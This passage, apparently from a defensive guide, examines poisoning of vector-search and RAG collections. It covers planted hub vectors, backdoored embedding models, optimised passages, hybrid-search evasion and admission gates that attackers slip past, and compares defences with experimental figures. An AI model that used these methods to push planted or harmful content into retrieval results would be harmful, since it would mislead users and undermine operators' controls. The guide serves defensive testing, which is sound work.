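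An attacker who supplies the embedding model can place any text anywhere in the embedding space. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model so that a rare string of characters had the same effect on a vector as the words "apple pie". They appended the string to random texts and added these to the collection. The texts then appeared in the results for 92.6% to 100% of queries about apple pie and filled 23% to 41% of the result places. They appeared for at most 0.2% of 1,000 ordinary queries, so a general quality test would not detect the change. An operator who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger takes this risk. Recomputing the embeddings does not help, because the altered model computes them.

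### Larger collections

Li and colleagues tested collections of 100,000 records, which is small for a production system. Their attack depends on the planted share, so the same 1% of an 8.8-million-passage collection would be 88,000 records, and even one vector for every 1,000 stored would be 8,800. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted 100 passages, about 0.001% of their collection. Using the ideal centre vectors, they estimated that success would rise further with up to 1,000 passages, or about 0.01%.

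A large collection does not protect a vulnerable model, however. At least one of fifty passages made from MS MARCO questions to attack Contriever reached the top 20 for every HotpotQA question in a collection of 5.2 million, but for only 69.8% of queries in a collection of 8,600 arguments. A long vector scores higher by inner product than ordinary ones, however many there are, so adding genuine documents does little to push it out of the results.

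It is unclear whether a hub image would still come back for unrelated captions in a much larger gallery. The largest gallery that Zhang and colleagues attacked held 5,000 photos. In a gallery of millions, most captions would have many good matches, and some of these would probably score above a hub's average of 0.392.

How much a collection's size protects it also depends on how an attacker can add records. Uploading 88,000 documents one at a time is a lot of work and hard to hide. But someone who publishes a ready-made collection with its embeddings controls the whole file, so planting 1% is no harder than planting 0.001%. Tests on a copy of the system should treat these cases separately. If a collection came with its vectors, the tester can add vectors at the cluster centres, at 0.1% and at 1% of the collection, and measure occupancy on ordinary queries from the log. If it accepts only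 text, a more realistic test is to plant a few dozen optimised passages and embed them with the live model.

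## Choosing the index and its settings

The right index and settings can stop a crafted query that relies on the search missing a near neighbour, but they do little about a planted item that lies close to the query, because any index that works well will find it.

### Whether exact search is affordable

Exact search removes every index error, so it prevents the graph traps, the walk against LSH and the misses at cluster borders. It does not fix embedding errors.

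Exact search takes much more computing time than HNSW. With 500,000 documents, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 70.5 milliseconds per query for exact search and 0.7 for HNSW. Whether exact search is too slow depends on the traffic. At 70.5 milliseconds per query, a service with 100,000 queries a day would need just under two hours of computing a day. One with ten million queries would need about 196 hours a day, or at least nine machines running at that speed, before allowing for busy periods.

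The speed of exact search also varies a lot between systems. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, timed searches with pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. Searching 10,000 vectors of 960 numbers each took about 36 milliseconds, roughly 25 times as long per vector as in Chen and colleagues' test. Neon found that exact searches became slow from 50,000 vectors.

A service that lacks the compute to run exact search on every query can still run it on a sample. If an exact search takes as much compute as 100 HNSW searches, rechecking 1% of queries afterwards doubles the total compute used for search. The search engine Vespa has a query option for this purpose, and Zvec's *HNSW Index* describes a similar one for the vector database Zvec.

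Operators do not always know whether their search is exact or approximate. pgvector searches exactly until someone adds an index, and Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL company, warns that an approximate index, unlike an ordinary database index, changes a query's results. The vector database Weaviate offers a "dynamic" index that searches exactly for customers with little data and switches to HNSW for larger ones. On its cloud service, new collections get HNSW by default if the server cluster is optimised for performance, and a cluster-based index called HFresh if it is optimised for cost.

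### Which approximate index

Li and colleagues ran the main test of their Black-Hole Attack on four kinds of search. They tried to tune each approximate index to about 90% recall on the clean data. The table shows occupancy of the top ten, and the last column shows HNSW's recall@10 before the attack.

| Model, collection | Exact | HNSW | IVF | IVF-PQ | Clean HNSW recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
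| Contriever, HotpotQA | 93.7% | 94.5% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 80.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 88.8% |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 83.2% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 93.5% |
| BGE, HotpotQA | 94.7% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| BGE, MS MARCO | 71.4% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 88.3% |
| BGE, Natural Questions | 81.2% | 81.6% | 81.4% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| GTE, HotpotQA | 72.5% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
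| GTE, MS MARCO | 57.9% | 40.2% | 59.6% | 63.2% | 22.8% |
| GTE, Natural Questions | 64.5% | 57.3% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 64.2% |

All four indexes remain exposed to planted vectors. IVF and IVF-PQ returned slightly more of them than exact search in every row, perhaps because an index that misses genuine neighbours leaves more places in the results for planted ones.

Two entries are misleading. With GTE on MS MARCO, HNSW appears to cut occupancy from 57.9% to 40.2%. But before any attack, this index found only 22.8% of the true neighbours, against a target of 90%. It missed planted vectors because it missed most neighbours, planted or not, and it still returned at least one planted vector for 52.5% of queries.

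The 92.4% occupancy for IVF-PQ with BGE on Natural Questions cannot be right. Planted vectors appeared in the top ten for 92.6% of those queries, and the first of them ranked 2.16 on average. Genuine items therefore took an average of at least 1.16 of the ten places in those results, so occupancy can be at most 92.6% × 0.884, or 81.9%. The unrounded entry, 92.35, is identical to IVF's retrieval success rate in the same row, so it is probably a copying error.

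An October 2026 revision of the study used the full collections. With 1% of the vectors planted, occupancy was 77.0% on HotpotQA, 54.9% on MS MARCO and 52.9% on Natural Questions. HNSW returned more planted vectors than exact search for every model and collection, so its apparent advantage with GTE disappeared.

The choice between approximate indexes therefore depends on how many neighbours each one misses and how much time and memory it needs. Alibaba Cloud recommends HNSW as the default for pgvector because it is faster at the same recall, although it takes longer to build and uses more memory. DigitalOcean's *Best Practices for PostgreSQL Vector Search* gives similar advice for small and medium workloads. IVF has one advantage for a defender, which is that an operator can calculate a safe distance for each stored item. HNSW allows no such calculation, DiskANN's guarantee requires the slow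 build, and most LSH designs that withstand adaptive attackers need far more memory.

### How wide a search

A longer candidate list, set by ef_search, makes an HNSW search miss fewer neighbours. In Apache Doris's published tests, which ran ordinary queries on a million image vectors, an index with 32 links per vector found the single nearest neighbour for 95.5% of queries at an ef_search of 32, and for 99.5% at 96. At these rates, a moderation system that acts on the nearest match would miss about one match in 22 at the lower setting and one in 200 at the higher.

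The number of links, usually called M, also affects misses. With ef_search kept at 32, doubling the links from 32 to 64 raised recall@100 from 0.75 to 0.90. But at 64 links, keeping 160 candidates instead of 80 while building the graph lowered recall@100 from 0.90 to 0.81, although the same page says that a larger value generally improves recall. It is therefore safer to measure recall on one's own vectors than to rely on rules of thumb. Several settings found the nearest neighbour every time, but the recall@1 figures are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests only 200 test queries. A perfect score on 200 queries rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%.

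Default settings differ widely. Doris keeps 32 candidates during a search and pgvector keeps 40. According to Weaviate's *Vector index*, Weaviate keeps eight times the number of results requested, with a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 500. Weaviate reports little gain in recall above 512 candidates. Qdrant, another vector database, allows 16 links per vector by default, half as many as Doris and Weaviate, and advises users to measure recall on queries like those in their workload before changing anything. In Vespa's documentation, recall@10 is about 70% with one choice of graph settings and 92% with another.

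None of these widths would be enough for the worst adversarial inputs. Searching Indyk and Xu's collection of a million points required a list of about 100,000 candidates, 200 times Weaviate's maximum. A wider search helps in the more common case, where the right item lies just beyond where the search stopped.

The choice of index and settings does not keep planted documents out of the search results. Chen and colleagues planted 60 documents among 2 million and varied ef_search on a graph with M = 16.

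| ef_search | Questions with a planted document in the top five |
|---|---|
| 16 | 68.5% |
| 128 | 73.8% |
| 256 | 74.1% |

The wider search found planted documents that the narrow one had missed, as it does with genuine documents. Changing M had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues reported much the same for planted vectors in their October revision. Exact search gave an occupancy of 77.3%, and HNSW stayed within 10% of that for ef_search from 16 to 256 and M from 4 to 64. IVF was about as stable with 16 to 256 clusters opened and with 1,024 to 8,192 clusters in total.

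Narrowing the search is therefore a poor defence. Even at ef_search 16, planted documents were retrieved for more than two thirds of the questions, and a search that narrow also misses genuine results. The operator should choose the search width based on how many misses the application can tolerate, and deal with planted documents elsewhere.

### Searches with a filter

Many searches return only items with a certain label, such as a language, a customer or a type of source. *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to combine a filter with an index, each of which fails differently.

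pgvector uses post-filtering, which searches first and then discards items with the wrong label. With its default of 40 candidates and a filter that matches 10% of the rows, about four results remain on average. On a database that several customers share, an attacker could plant 40 items very close to a common question and fill the candidate list of another customer's search. The filter would then remove all of them, and that customer would get no results. Because the planted items are never returned, checking the results would not reveal the cause. According to pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*, a copy of pgvector's documentation, operators of pgvector 0.8.0 or later can remedy this by letting the search continue until it has enough matching results or reaches a set limit.

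In-filtering checks the label while walking the graph and follows only links to matching items. A strict filter removes most of the links, so the search may not reach many matching items. One remedy, ACORN, also looks at the neighbours of neighbours. Weaviate has used a filter strategy of that name by default since version 1.34. Jiang and colleagues gave ACORN their lowest rating for all three types of filter they tested, meaning it often fell short of the target recall or was much slower than other methods. They were comparing it with their own index, and Weaviate's version may behave differently. Even so, a test of a filtered system should include its strictest filters.

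Pre-filtering applies the label first and then compares the query with every remaining item, so it cannot miss anything, but it is slow if many items remain. Weaviate switches to it when a filter leaves fewer than 40,000 items. Comparing a query with 40,000 items would take about 6 milliseconds at the speed Chen and colleagues measured.

A filter can also keep planted items out, which a wider search cannot do. Jiang and colleagues give the example of limiting a medical search to manufacturers' instructions and papers in reputable journals, which leaves out social media posts. A document planted in a post then cannot appear in the results, however close it is to the question. This works only if the operator assigns the labels, because an uploader who can choose a document's label can choose the trusted one.

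### Whether to rescore with full vectors

In a compressed index, rescoring a shortlist with the full vectors undoes most of the damage from two items sharing a code.

Tewary, Gantayat and Zhang (2026), in *AQR-HNSW*, describe a three-step search. It first searches an HNSW graph using vectors compressed to one byte per number, a quarter of their usual size. It then compares the original query with the decompressed candidates, and finally computes exact distances for the leading ones. On standard benchmarks, this kept recall above 98% with 2.5 to 3.3 times the throughput of existing HNSW software according to the abstract, or 1.8 to 2.5 times according to the introduction.

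Part of the gain comes from rescoring at most k candidates when the second step's estimates place the k-th candidate clearly closer than the next one. This saves time on ordinary queries, but it relies on the estimates that an attacker would try to distort. If a crafted query makes a genuine match look far away and k other items look close, the gap after the k-th candidate is large, and the system doesn't rescore the genuine match. An operator who uses rescoring as protection should rescore all of a fixed shortlist that is long enough for the bound on rounding error given earlier.

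Re-ranking a shortlist of 100 with the full vectors adds only 100 distance calculations to a search that has usually made thousands. The increase in storage is more significant, because the system must keep the full vectors as well as the codes. For ten million embeddings of 768 numbers, the full vectors take about 31 GB, and codes of one byte per number take about 8 GB. The full vectors can stay on disk if reading 100 of them per query is fast enough for the service.

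Rescoring does not remove planted vectors, and heavier compression does not solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues reduced the product quantization codes to 48 parts, occupancy fell from about 77% to about 50%, but accuracy on ordinary queries also fell. With 64 parts or more, the attack worked as before. Re-ranking is a separate step in which a second model uses the text instead of the stored vectors. Chen and colleagues re-ranked the top 50 documents and kept five, which lowered the retrieval success of their planted documents by between 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points.

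### Secret seeds and rebuilding

A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, determines the random choices in an index, such as LSH's bit positions, HNSW's layers and the points from which IVF usually starts its clustering. An attacker who has a copy of the collection, the settings and the seed may be able to build an identical index and search it for misses without querying the live system. The operator can easily keep the seed secret by drawing a long random number for each build and treating it like a password. Chen and colleagues seeded their test graphs with 42, 43 and 44, which makes the experiment easier to repeat, but an attacker would try such numbers first.

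Keeping the seed secret gives limited protection, because the walk against LSH works without it, using only the answers to about 240 queries. Rebuilding the index with a new seed makes the failing queries the attacker found nearly useless, since each has at most a 1.7% chance of failing again. But if the index is rebuilt nightly, the attacker has a whole day to repeat the walk, so rebuilding also needs a limit on queries per account.

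With HNSW, a secret seed probably conceals even less about which queries will fail. The seed sets the layers, but the links in the bottom layer depend mostly on the vectors, so a gap in one build may also appear in the next. Nobody seems to have measured how often a query that fails on one HNSW build fails on another. A tester can find out by building five copies with different seeds and running every failing query on each. If a query fails on only one copy, a rebuild will probably fix it. If it fails on all five, the cause is in the data or the settings.

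Rebuilding an index also restores recall lost through routine updates. According to Alibaba Cloud, an IVF index in pgvector needs rebuilding after new data arrive to give the best recall. HNSW can add items without a rebuild, but repeated deletion and replacement leave some vectors unreachable. Rebuilding can be quick. In an example from Apache Doris, building an HNSW index over a million 128-dimensional vectors took 15 seconds.

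A rebuild can also lower recall. Doris keeps a separate index for each data file, and routine maintenance merges small files into larger ones. With the same settings, recall@100 was 0.79 for an index over one million rows and 0.67 for one over three million. The recall test therefore has to be repeated after every merge or rebuild.

Rebuilding the index leaves planted vectors in place because it only reorganises the same vectors. New data does not reliably dilute them either. When Li and colleagues added records from other datasets equal to half the collection, occupancy on MS MARCO fell by only about 1%. It fell further on HotpotQA, but planted vectors still took 33% of the places.

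Recomputing every embedding from its text does remove them. Li and colleagues estimate that doing this for 138 million web documents would take more than ten hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or cost about $166 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model and $1,079 with the larger one. They consider this impractical to do often. But an operator who has imported a ready-made collection from a stranger needs to do it only once, before the collection goes live.

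## Choosing the embedding model and similarity measure

Once an operator has recomputed every embedding, all stored vectors come from the operator's own model. An attacker then needs text or images that this model places near other people's queries. How hard that is depends on the model and the similarity measure. Changing the model later means embedding the whole collection again, so it is better to test candidate models before launch.

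### Distance measures and vector length

Li and colleagues ran most of their planted-vector tests with cosine similarity but repeated one with Euclidean distance. Both runs of that test used Contriever, exact search and the same planting scheme as the main test.

| Collection | Occupancy, Euclidean | Occupancy, cosine | Average rank of first planted item, Euclidean | Average rank of first planted item, cosine |
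|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 99% | 94% | 1.06 | 1.62 |
| MS MARCO | 97% | 81% | 1.26 | 2.51 |
| Natural Questions | 98% | 83% | 1.19 | 2.15 |

Cosine similarity resists a vector planted at the centre of the genuine vectors better than Euclidean distance does, because it ignores length and a vector at the centre is short. Suppose every genuine vector has length 1 and the average similarity between two of them is 0.25. Their average squared distance is then 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. The centre has length √0.25 = 0.5, and its average squared distance to the genuine vectors is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Normalising the centre to length 1 raises that distance to 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The planted vector is still closer than a typical stored item, but by a third instead of a half.

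If the database scales every vector, including imported ones, to length 1 on insertion, Euclidean distance gives the same protection as cosine similarity. This is worth doing but is not much of a defence by itself, because planted vectors still took at least 81% of the places under cosine similarity.

The inner product without normalisation is riskier than cosine similarity, because long vectors score higher. An attacker who cannot write raw vectors has to find text that the model turns into a long vector, which is possible with some models. Ben-Tov and Sharif give an example using Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO and a question asking for the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse. The best genuine passage scored 1.97, and the question scored 2.36 against itself. The planted passage, which opened with an unrelated insult, scored 4.29. Under cosine similarity, no text can score higher than a copy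 of the question.

A second test on the same model shows that much of the attack's success came from vector length. Ten planted passages on one subject normally reached the top ten for nearly every question. When Ben-Tov and Sharif penalised long vectors, so that the passages could pass a filter set at the length of the longest genuine vector, they reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions.

### The same attack on nine models

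Ben-Tov and Sharif found large differences between the nine models in their GASLITE tests. In the table, search quality is nDCG@10 on ordinary questions. The last three columns give the share of unseen questions with a planted passage in the top ten.

| Model | Measure | Search quality | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Inner product | 0.21 | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
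| Contriever, further trained | Inner product | 0.41 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 0.42 | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 0.42 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Inner product | 0.39 | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | Inner product | 0.41 | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 0.41 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.37 | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Cosine | 0.40 | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

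Search quality is a poor guide to a model's exposure to planted passages. Arctic and all-mpnet-base-v2 differ by only 0.02 in search quality, yet a single planted passage was retrieved for ten times as many questions with Arctic as with all-mpnet-base-v2. An operator choosing between models of similar quality can therefore reduce exposure to this kind of attack with little loss in search quality.

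Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that inner-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models. The two Contriever models account for most of that difference, since the inner-product models ANCE and multi-qa-mpnet were less vulnerable than the cosine models Arctic and E5. ANCE's final step is a layer normalisation, which probably keeps its vectors at similar lengths. The closest comparison is between the two models built on MPNet, where the inner-product version was about twice as exposed to an attack using ten passages. But they also differ in how they combine a text's token vectors into one, so the similarity measure may not be the only cause.

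Li and colleagues' results also suggest that Contriever's unusual weakness comes mostly from the length of its vectors. With cosine similarity, its occupancy averaged 86% over the three collections, close to BGE's 82%. GTE did better, at 65%, but no operator would accept planted items in two thirds of the places. Switching Contriever to cosine similarity removes the advantage of long vectors, but it also changes the rankings of a model trained to use the inner product, so the operator has to measure search quality again.

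### Why some cosine models are easier to attack

E5 and MiniLM both use cosine similarity, so vector length cannot explain the gap between them. The optimiser did not work better on E5 either. When it targeted a single known question, its passages reached an average similarity of 0.971 on E5 and 0.974 on MiniLM.

Ben-Tov and Sharif point instead to anisotropy, where a model's vectors crowd into one part of the space, so even unrelated texts look similar. Their toxic statements had an average similarity to randomly chosen questions of 0.685 on E5, compared with 0.016 on MiniLM.

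Crowding appears to help an attacker by bringing the score of a vector at the centre closer to that of a perfect match. By the square-root rule from the earlier hub calculations, such a vector has an average similarity of 0.83 to the texts on E5, which is 45% of the way from an unrelated text (0.685) to a perfect match (1). On MiniLM, its average similarity is 0.13, only 11% of the way, so genuine matches are more likely to outscore it.

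The explanation does not fit every model. Arctic was the most vulnerable of the cosine models, but its unrelated texts had an average similarity of only 0.17. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation and leave its cause to later work. They suggest training models to spread their vectors more evenly, but did not test this.

Training data may matter too. Of the nine models, only Contriever was not trained on MS MARCO, the source of the test questions. It was also the only one on which a single passage stuffed with sample questions worked at all, reaching the top ten for 16.4% of unseen questions. A model that was not trained on queries like the operator's own may have a similar weakness.

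### Newer and commercial models

Newer models do not seem safer as a group. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked Qwen3-Embedding, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella, two of which are built on large language models. A passage aimed at one known question reached the top ten every time on all three. In the single-subject test, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as exposed as the average of the older models, and Stella was slightly less exposed.

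In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) attacked OpenAI's commercial text-embedding-3-small on 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum. Each attack planted two documents, one mostly harmless and one with harmful instructions, and changed at most 15% of their tokens to bring them closer to the target query. At least one of the two reached the top five results in 36 of 50 attacks, and both did in 19.

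The attacker's knowledge of the model mattered in a smaller test, which used MiniLM on 156,777 pages of a security company's documentation. Documents optimised for other collections and another model were not retrieved in any of three attempts, while documents optimised on MiniLM ranked first or second in all three. MiniLM was among the more resistant models in the GASLITE table, so ranking well there does not protect a narrow topic from an attacker who has a copy of the model.

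The success of attacks that use fluent, on-topic documents depends less on the embedding model. The topic attack by Chen and colleagues kept most of its success even against all-mpnet-base-v2, the most resistant model in the GASLITE table.

### Dimension and collection size

In Li and colleagues' tests with BGE models, a single central vector became less effective as the collection grew, but a set of centres that grew with the collection remained effective. With about one centre per hundred vectors, a centre ranked above every real neighbour for more than 84% of vectors under Euclidean distance and more than 74% under cosine similarity. This held at 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions.

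Small collections are vulnerable to planted vectors, which matters for services that give each customer a separate index. If a customer has only a few hundred documents, one planted vector can be the nearest neighbour of almost every query.

Shortening the vectors is unlikely to help much. Their centrality theorem depends on the effective dimension (V²/S in the earlier notation), which is roughly the number of dimensions that carry much of the variance. It was about 589 for their 768-dimensional embeddings. For vectors spread evenly in all directions, the theorem's condition gives the following minimum for a centre to beat every neighbour of a given vector with 95% probability.

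| Stored vectors | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 390 |
| 1 million | 440 |
| 1 billion | 570 |

A collection a million times larger needs fewer than twice as many dimensions. Below the minimum number of dimensions, the hub is no longer guaranteed but may remain. In the earlier calculation for evenly spread vectors, with 100 dimensions the centre was still as close as the nearest of a million neighbours. Cutting the dimensions from 768 to 256 to save memory should therefore leave central hubs largely intact.

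Binary vectors keep one bit per dimension, which makes length irrelevant, but they still have a centre, the string with the more common bit at every position. If 70% of the items share that bit at each position, the central string differs from a typical item in 30% of positions, while two random items differ in 42% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The central string is no closer than a random item only if each bit is 1 for half of the items.

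### Transforms that reduce hubs

Some methods change the vectors after the model has produced them, to make hubs less common. Li and colleagues tested four of these against their planted vectors, using Contriever and exact search:

- Z-score normalisation rescales every dimension to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
- Centring subtracts the collection's average vector from each vector and scales the result to length 1.
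- noHub computes new vectors that spread out evenly while close pairs stay close.
- TCPR changes the query, removing the part that points towards the centre of its nearest neighbours.

The table gives the range over the three collections. The last column compares the top ten results before and after the transform on a collection without planted items.

| Transform | Occupancy by planted vectors | Share of the original top ten kept |
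|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5–93.7% | 100% |
| Z-score | 65.4–83.1% | 85.8–89.7% |
| Centring | 1.7–12.3% | 58.7–76.7% |
| noHub | 0.7–47.3% | 5.5–11.4% |
| TCPR | 0.1% | 1.3–1.6% |

Centring, which subtracts the collection's average vector and rescales the result to length 1, works because much of a hub's similarity to other vectors comes from a component that the whole collection shares. Suppose vectors of length 1 in the same cluster have a similarity of 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the collection's average and 0.1 from the cluster's own subject. A vector planted at the cluster's centre then has a similarity of 0.71 to a query in that cluster and ranks above a genuine match at 0.70. After centring, the genuine match has a similarity of (0.70 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.50, and the planted vector ranks below it at √(0.1/0.6) = 0.41.

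The similarity specific to the subject remains. An attacker who aims at a narrow subject, where this part is large, should therefore lose less. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who made hubs from altered photos and sound clips. They found that known methods of reducing hubs did not stop hubs aimed at one concept, even when the attacker had not planned for the defence.

In an attacked collection, most of a query's nearest neighbours are planted, so TCPR removes from the query the direction that leads to them and almost eliminates the planted vectors from the results. In a clean collection, the nearest neighbours are the right answers, and TCPR removes the part of the query that matches them, leaving fewer than 2% of the original results on average.

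Overlap with the old ranking does not measure relevance, though. Kuffo and colleagues' labels showed that a long result list often holds few relevant passages, so many of the results that drop out may be irrelevant, and their replacements could even be better. But centring could also replace the one passage that answers the question. An operator can check by having a judge label the top ten results for a few hundred logged queries, with and without centring. For TCPR and noHub, the overlap is so low that a good result in this test would be surprising.

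### Combining vectors with word matching

Hybrid search combines vector similarity with a ranking by shared words, usually BM25. It can stop planted items that are close to the query only as vectors. A common way to merge the two lists gives an item 1/(60 + its rank) for each list it appears in and adds the results. An advertisement attached to a planted vector might rank first by vector and be missing from the word list, so it scores 1/61. A genuine document ranked 61st in both lists scores 2/121, which is slightly more. The protection is weaker for questions that share few words with any genuine document, and an attacker can also fill the planted item's text with likely search words.

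Thornton tested attacks that used planted text, giving the vector score 70%, 50% or 30% of the weight. The number of attacks in which both planted documents reached the top five was the same at all three weights.

| Collection | Documents optimised for | Vectors only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum, 67,941 posts | Vectors | 19 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Security forum, sample of 2,000 | Vectors and words | Not tested | 25 of 25 |
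| Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 | Vectors | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The first row is the paper's main result. It is a large improvement, though with no successes in 50 attempts, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Adding keywords to the finished documents did not help the attacker in any of 25 variations. Optimising for vectors and words together defeated the defence completely. The paper reports a success rate of only 20% to 44% for this attack because it also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless queries, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice. The target query still returned both documents every time.

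Thornton recommends giving vectors at most half the weight, but in the paper's own tests the combined attack succeeded more often as that weight fell. By the stricter definition of success, its success rate was 20% when vectors had 70% of the weight, 36% at 50% and 44% at 30%. More weight on words makes it easier for an attack to succeed by copying words. The simpler attack failed at all three weights.

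Copying also takes the least effort of any attack and needs no optimiser. Sung and colleagues planted documents containing the user's full query and searched with a hybrid of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from word counts. One such document per query reached the top ten for every claim in a collection of scientific abstracts and for 88.9% of queries in a medical collection.

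An attacker can also succeed with only part of the query. For scientific claims with at least eight distinctive words, five documents containing two of those words chosen at random reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. Vector search alone would not have stopped copies of the whole query, since with BGE-small, a small neural embedding model, at least one of five copies reached the top ten for every query in both collections.

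How much hybrid search reduces retrieval quality depends on how good each half is. Thornton did not measure this. In Sung and colleagues' clean collection of scientific abstracts, nDCG@10 was 0.662 for BM25 alone, 0.295 for their simple vectors and 0.465 for the two combined, so adding the weaker half lowered the score. BGE-small scored 0.713 alone, but they did not test it in combination with BM25. An operator has to compare BM25, the live embedding model and the two combined on labelled queries. The attack test should include documents that copy the wording of real queries as well as documents optimised for the vectors.

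## Detecting and filtering planted items

A planted document that copies the wording of likely questions gets past both vector and word matching, so operators also need to filter out planted items before indexing or detect them afterwards. How well these checks work depends mostly on what the attacker could insert. A raw vector at the centre of a cluster leaves clear traces, but a fluent document on the right topic leaves very few.

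### Who may add items

For every item, the ingestion system should record which account or feed supplied it, when it arrived, and the original text. When someone finds a planted document, the operator can remove everything else from the same source. The system has to identify the source on its own, because a document can cite anything. Li and colleagues, in their October revision, point to research in which malicious texts carried invented but plausible attributions.

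Provenance checks work best when few people can write to the collection. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* notes that RAGShield, a system that applies signed supply-chain records to incoming documents, does not stop an insider with a valid key. *Coverage Is Not Containment* points out that public wikis, forums and support tickets usually have no way to verify who a contributor is, and that an attacker can spread documents over several accounts. For collections like these, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* proposes limiting the exposure of newly added documents.

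### Refusing or recomputing vectors

A system that accepts only text and images and computes every embedding itself rules out planted vectors. For an imported collection, recomputing the embeddings once before launch, as recommended earlier, also rules them out.

Recomputing the vectors for a random sample of records can show whether a downloaded file has been altered, with less computation than recomputing them all. As with test queries, a sample of 300 records is 95% likely to include a mismatch if 1% of the collection is altered, and about 3,000 are needed if 0.1% is altered. The comparison should allow for small rounding differences, but one clear mismatch is enough reason to discard all the supplied vectors. Samples of this size will probably miss ten altered records in a million, so a sensitive collection still needs full recomputation even if the sample matches.

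### Signed vectors

An attacker can also alter vectors after the system has computed them, for instance by using a stolen database password. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant, Weaviate, Milvus and pgvector. None had a built-in check that a stored vector was still the one the embedding model had produced.

Wanger proposes a protocol called VectorPin. Right after the model produces a vector, the embedding service computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the vector and another of the source text. It signs both hashes, the model's name and the time with a private key. Anyone with the public key can later check the record. The check can detect an unknown key, an invalid signature, a changed vector, a changed text or the wrong model.

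Signature checks would expose a vector that an intruder inserted at a cluster centre, because the intruder cannot sign it and no existing signature fits it. An intruder could still copy a genuine vector with its signature and attach an advertisement to it. The protocol allows a quicker check of the signature alone, so the verifier catches this only if the operator also gives it the stored text. Wanger suggests checking records at retrieval and re-verifying the whole store every night or every hour. The hash covers the exact bytes, so a system that scales vectors to length 1 must do that before signing.

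VectorPin does not help if the attacker has the signing key or controls the embedding service. It also accepts a planted document that came in through the normal route, because the model embedded that text correctly and the service signed the result.

Wanger developed the protocol to counter people who hide stolen data inside vectors, and tested whether statistical detectors could replace it. On five embedding models, the detectors did no better than guessing at spotting small rotations of the vectors. An attacker who knew the detectors could also evade them with other changes.

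### Screening documents on arrival

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for RAG systems, lists four signals that admission filters use: perplexity, distance from ordinary documents, hubness, and similarity between documents.

Perplexity filters catch the gibberish that simple optimisers produce but are close to useless against fluent text. Chen and colleagues applied one to the 40 documents they had planted among 2 million Wikipedia texts. A threshold strict enough to remove 20 of the 40 also removed 25.6% of the genuine documents, or about 512,000. The attack would still have worked with the remaining 20, since it keeps most of its effect with half its documents.

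A hubness gate keeps a fixed set of test queries and rejects any new document that would enter the top results for too many of them. *Coverage Is Not Containment* tested such a gate with 5,570 queries on a collection of 100,000 documents, with the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine documents. The attack placed ten documents close to one target query. Each was near few test queries, so the gate admitted all ten, and they filled the target query's top ten results. When the planted documents were ordinary text that repeated the query's terms and added a false claim, the language model gave that claim for 88% of the targets.

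The paper then tested checks on groups of new documents. A check for bursts of near-identical documents caught every tight cluster, so the attacker spread the documents out. Against all the group checks combined, the attacker still took an average of 4.5 of the ten places. Attacks are hard to tell from ordinary uploads because a company uploading a batch of manuals on one product also adds many similar documents at once. The best classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

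A detector that also had access to users' queries caught all of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Those queries exist only once people start searching, so the operator has to keep checking documents after admitting them.

### Scanning the collection for hubs

A hub scan looks for stored vectors that come back too often. Li and colleagues describe a simple version, which they tested against their own planted vectors:

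1. Divide the stored vectors into clusters.
2. Pick 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster at random, and at least one, to serve as probes.
3. Search the collection with each probe and record the top-k.
4. Count how many probes returned each stored vector.
5. Take the median of these counts, leaving out the vectors that no probe returned.
6. Remove every vector whose count is more than twice the median.

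For example, if the median is 1, the scan removes every vector that three or more probes returned. Sampling from each cluster matters because the attacker plants vectors at many cluster centres, and probes from a few large clusters would miss those planted at the others.

The table shows the occupancy of the top ten results before and after the scan. The April test used collections of 100,000 records, and the October revision used the full collections. Planted vectors made up 1% of each collection.

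| Collection | April | October, attacker copied the collection | October, attacker used public questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93.66% → 1.06% | 76.97% → 7.09% | 93.36% → 91.90% |
| MS MARCO | 80.50% → 1.05% | 54.87% → 1.50% | 38.99% → 17.37% |
| Natural Questions | 83.15% → 31.78% | 52.91% → 1.63% | 81.45% → 68.13% |

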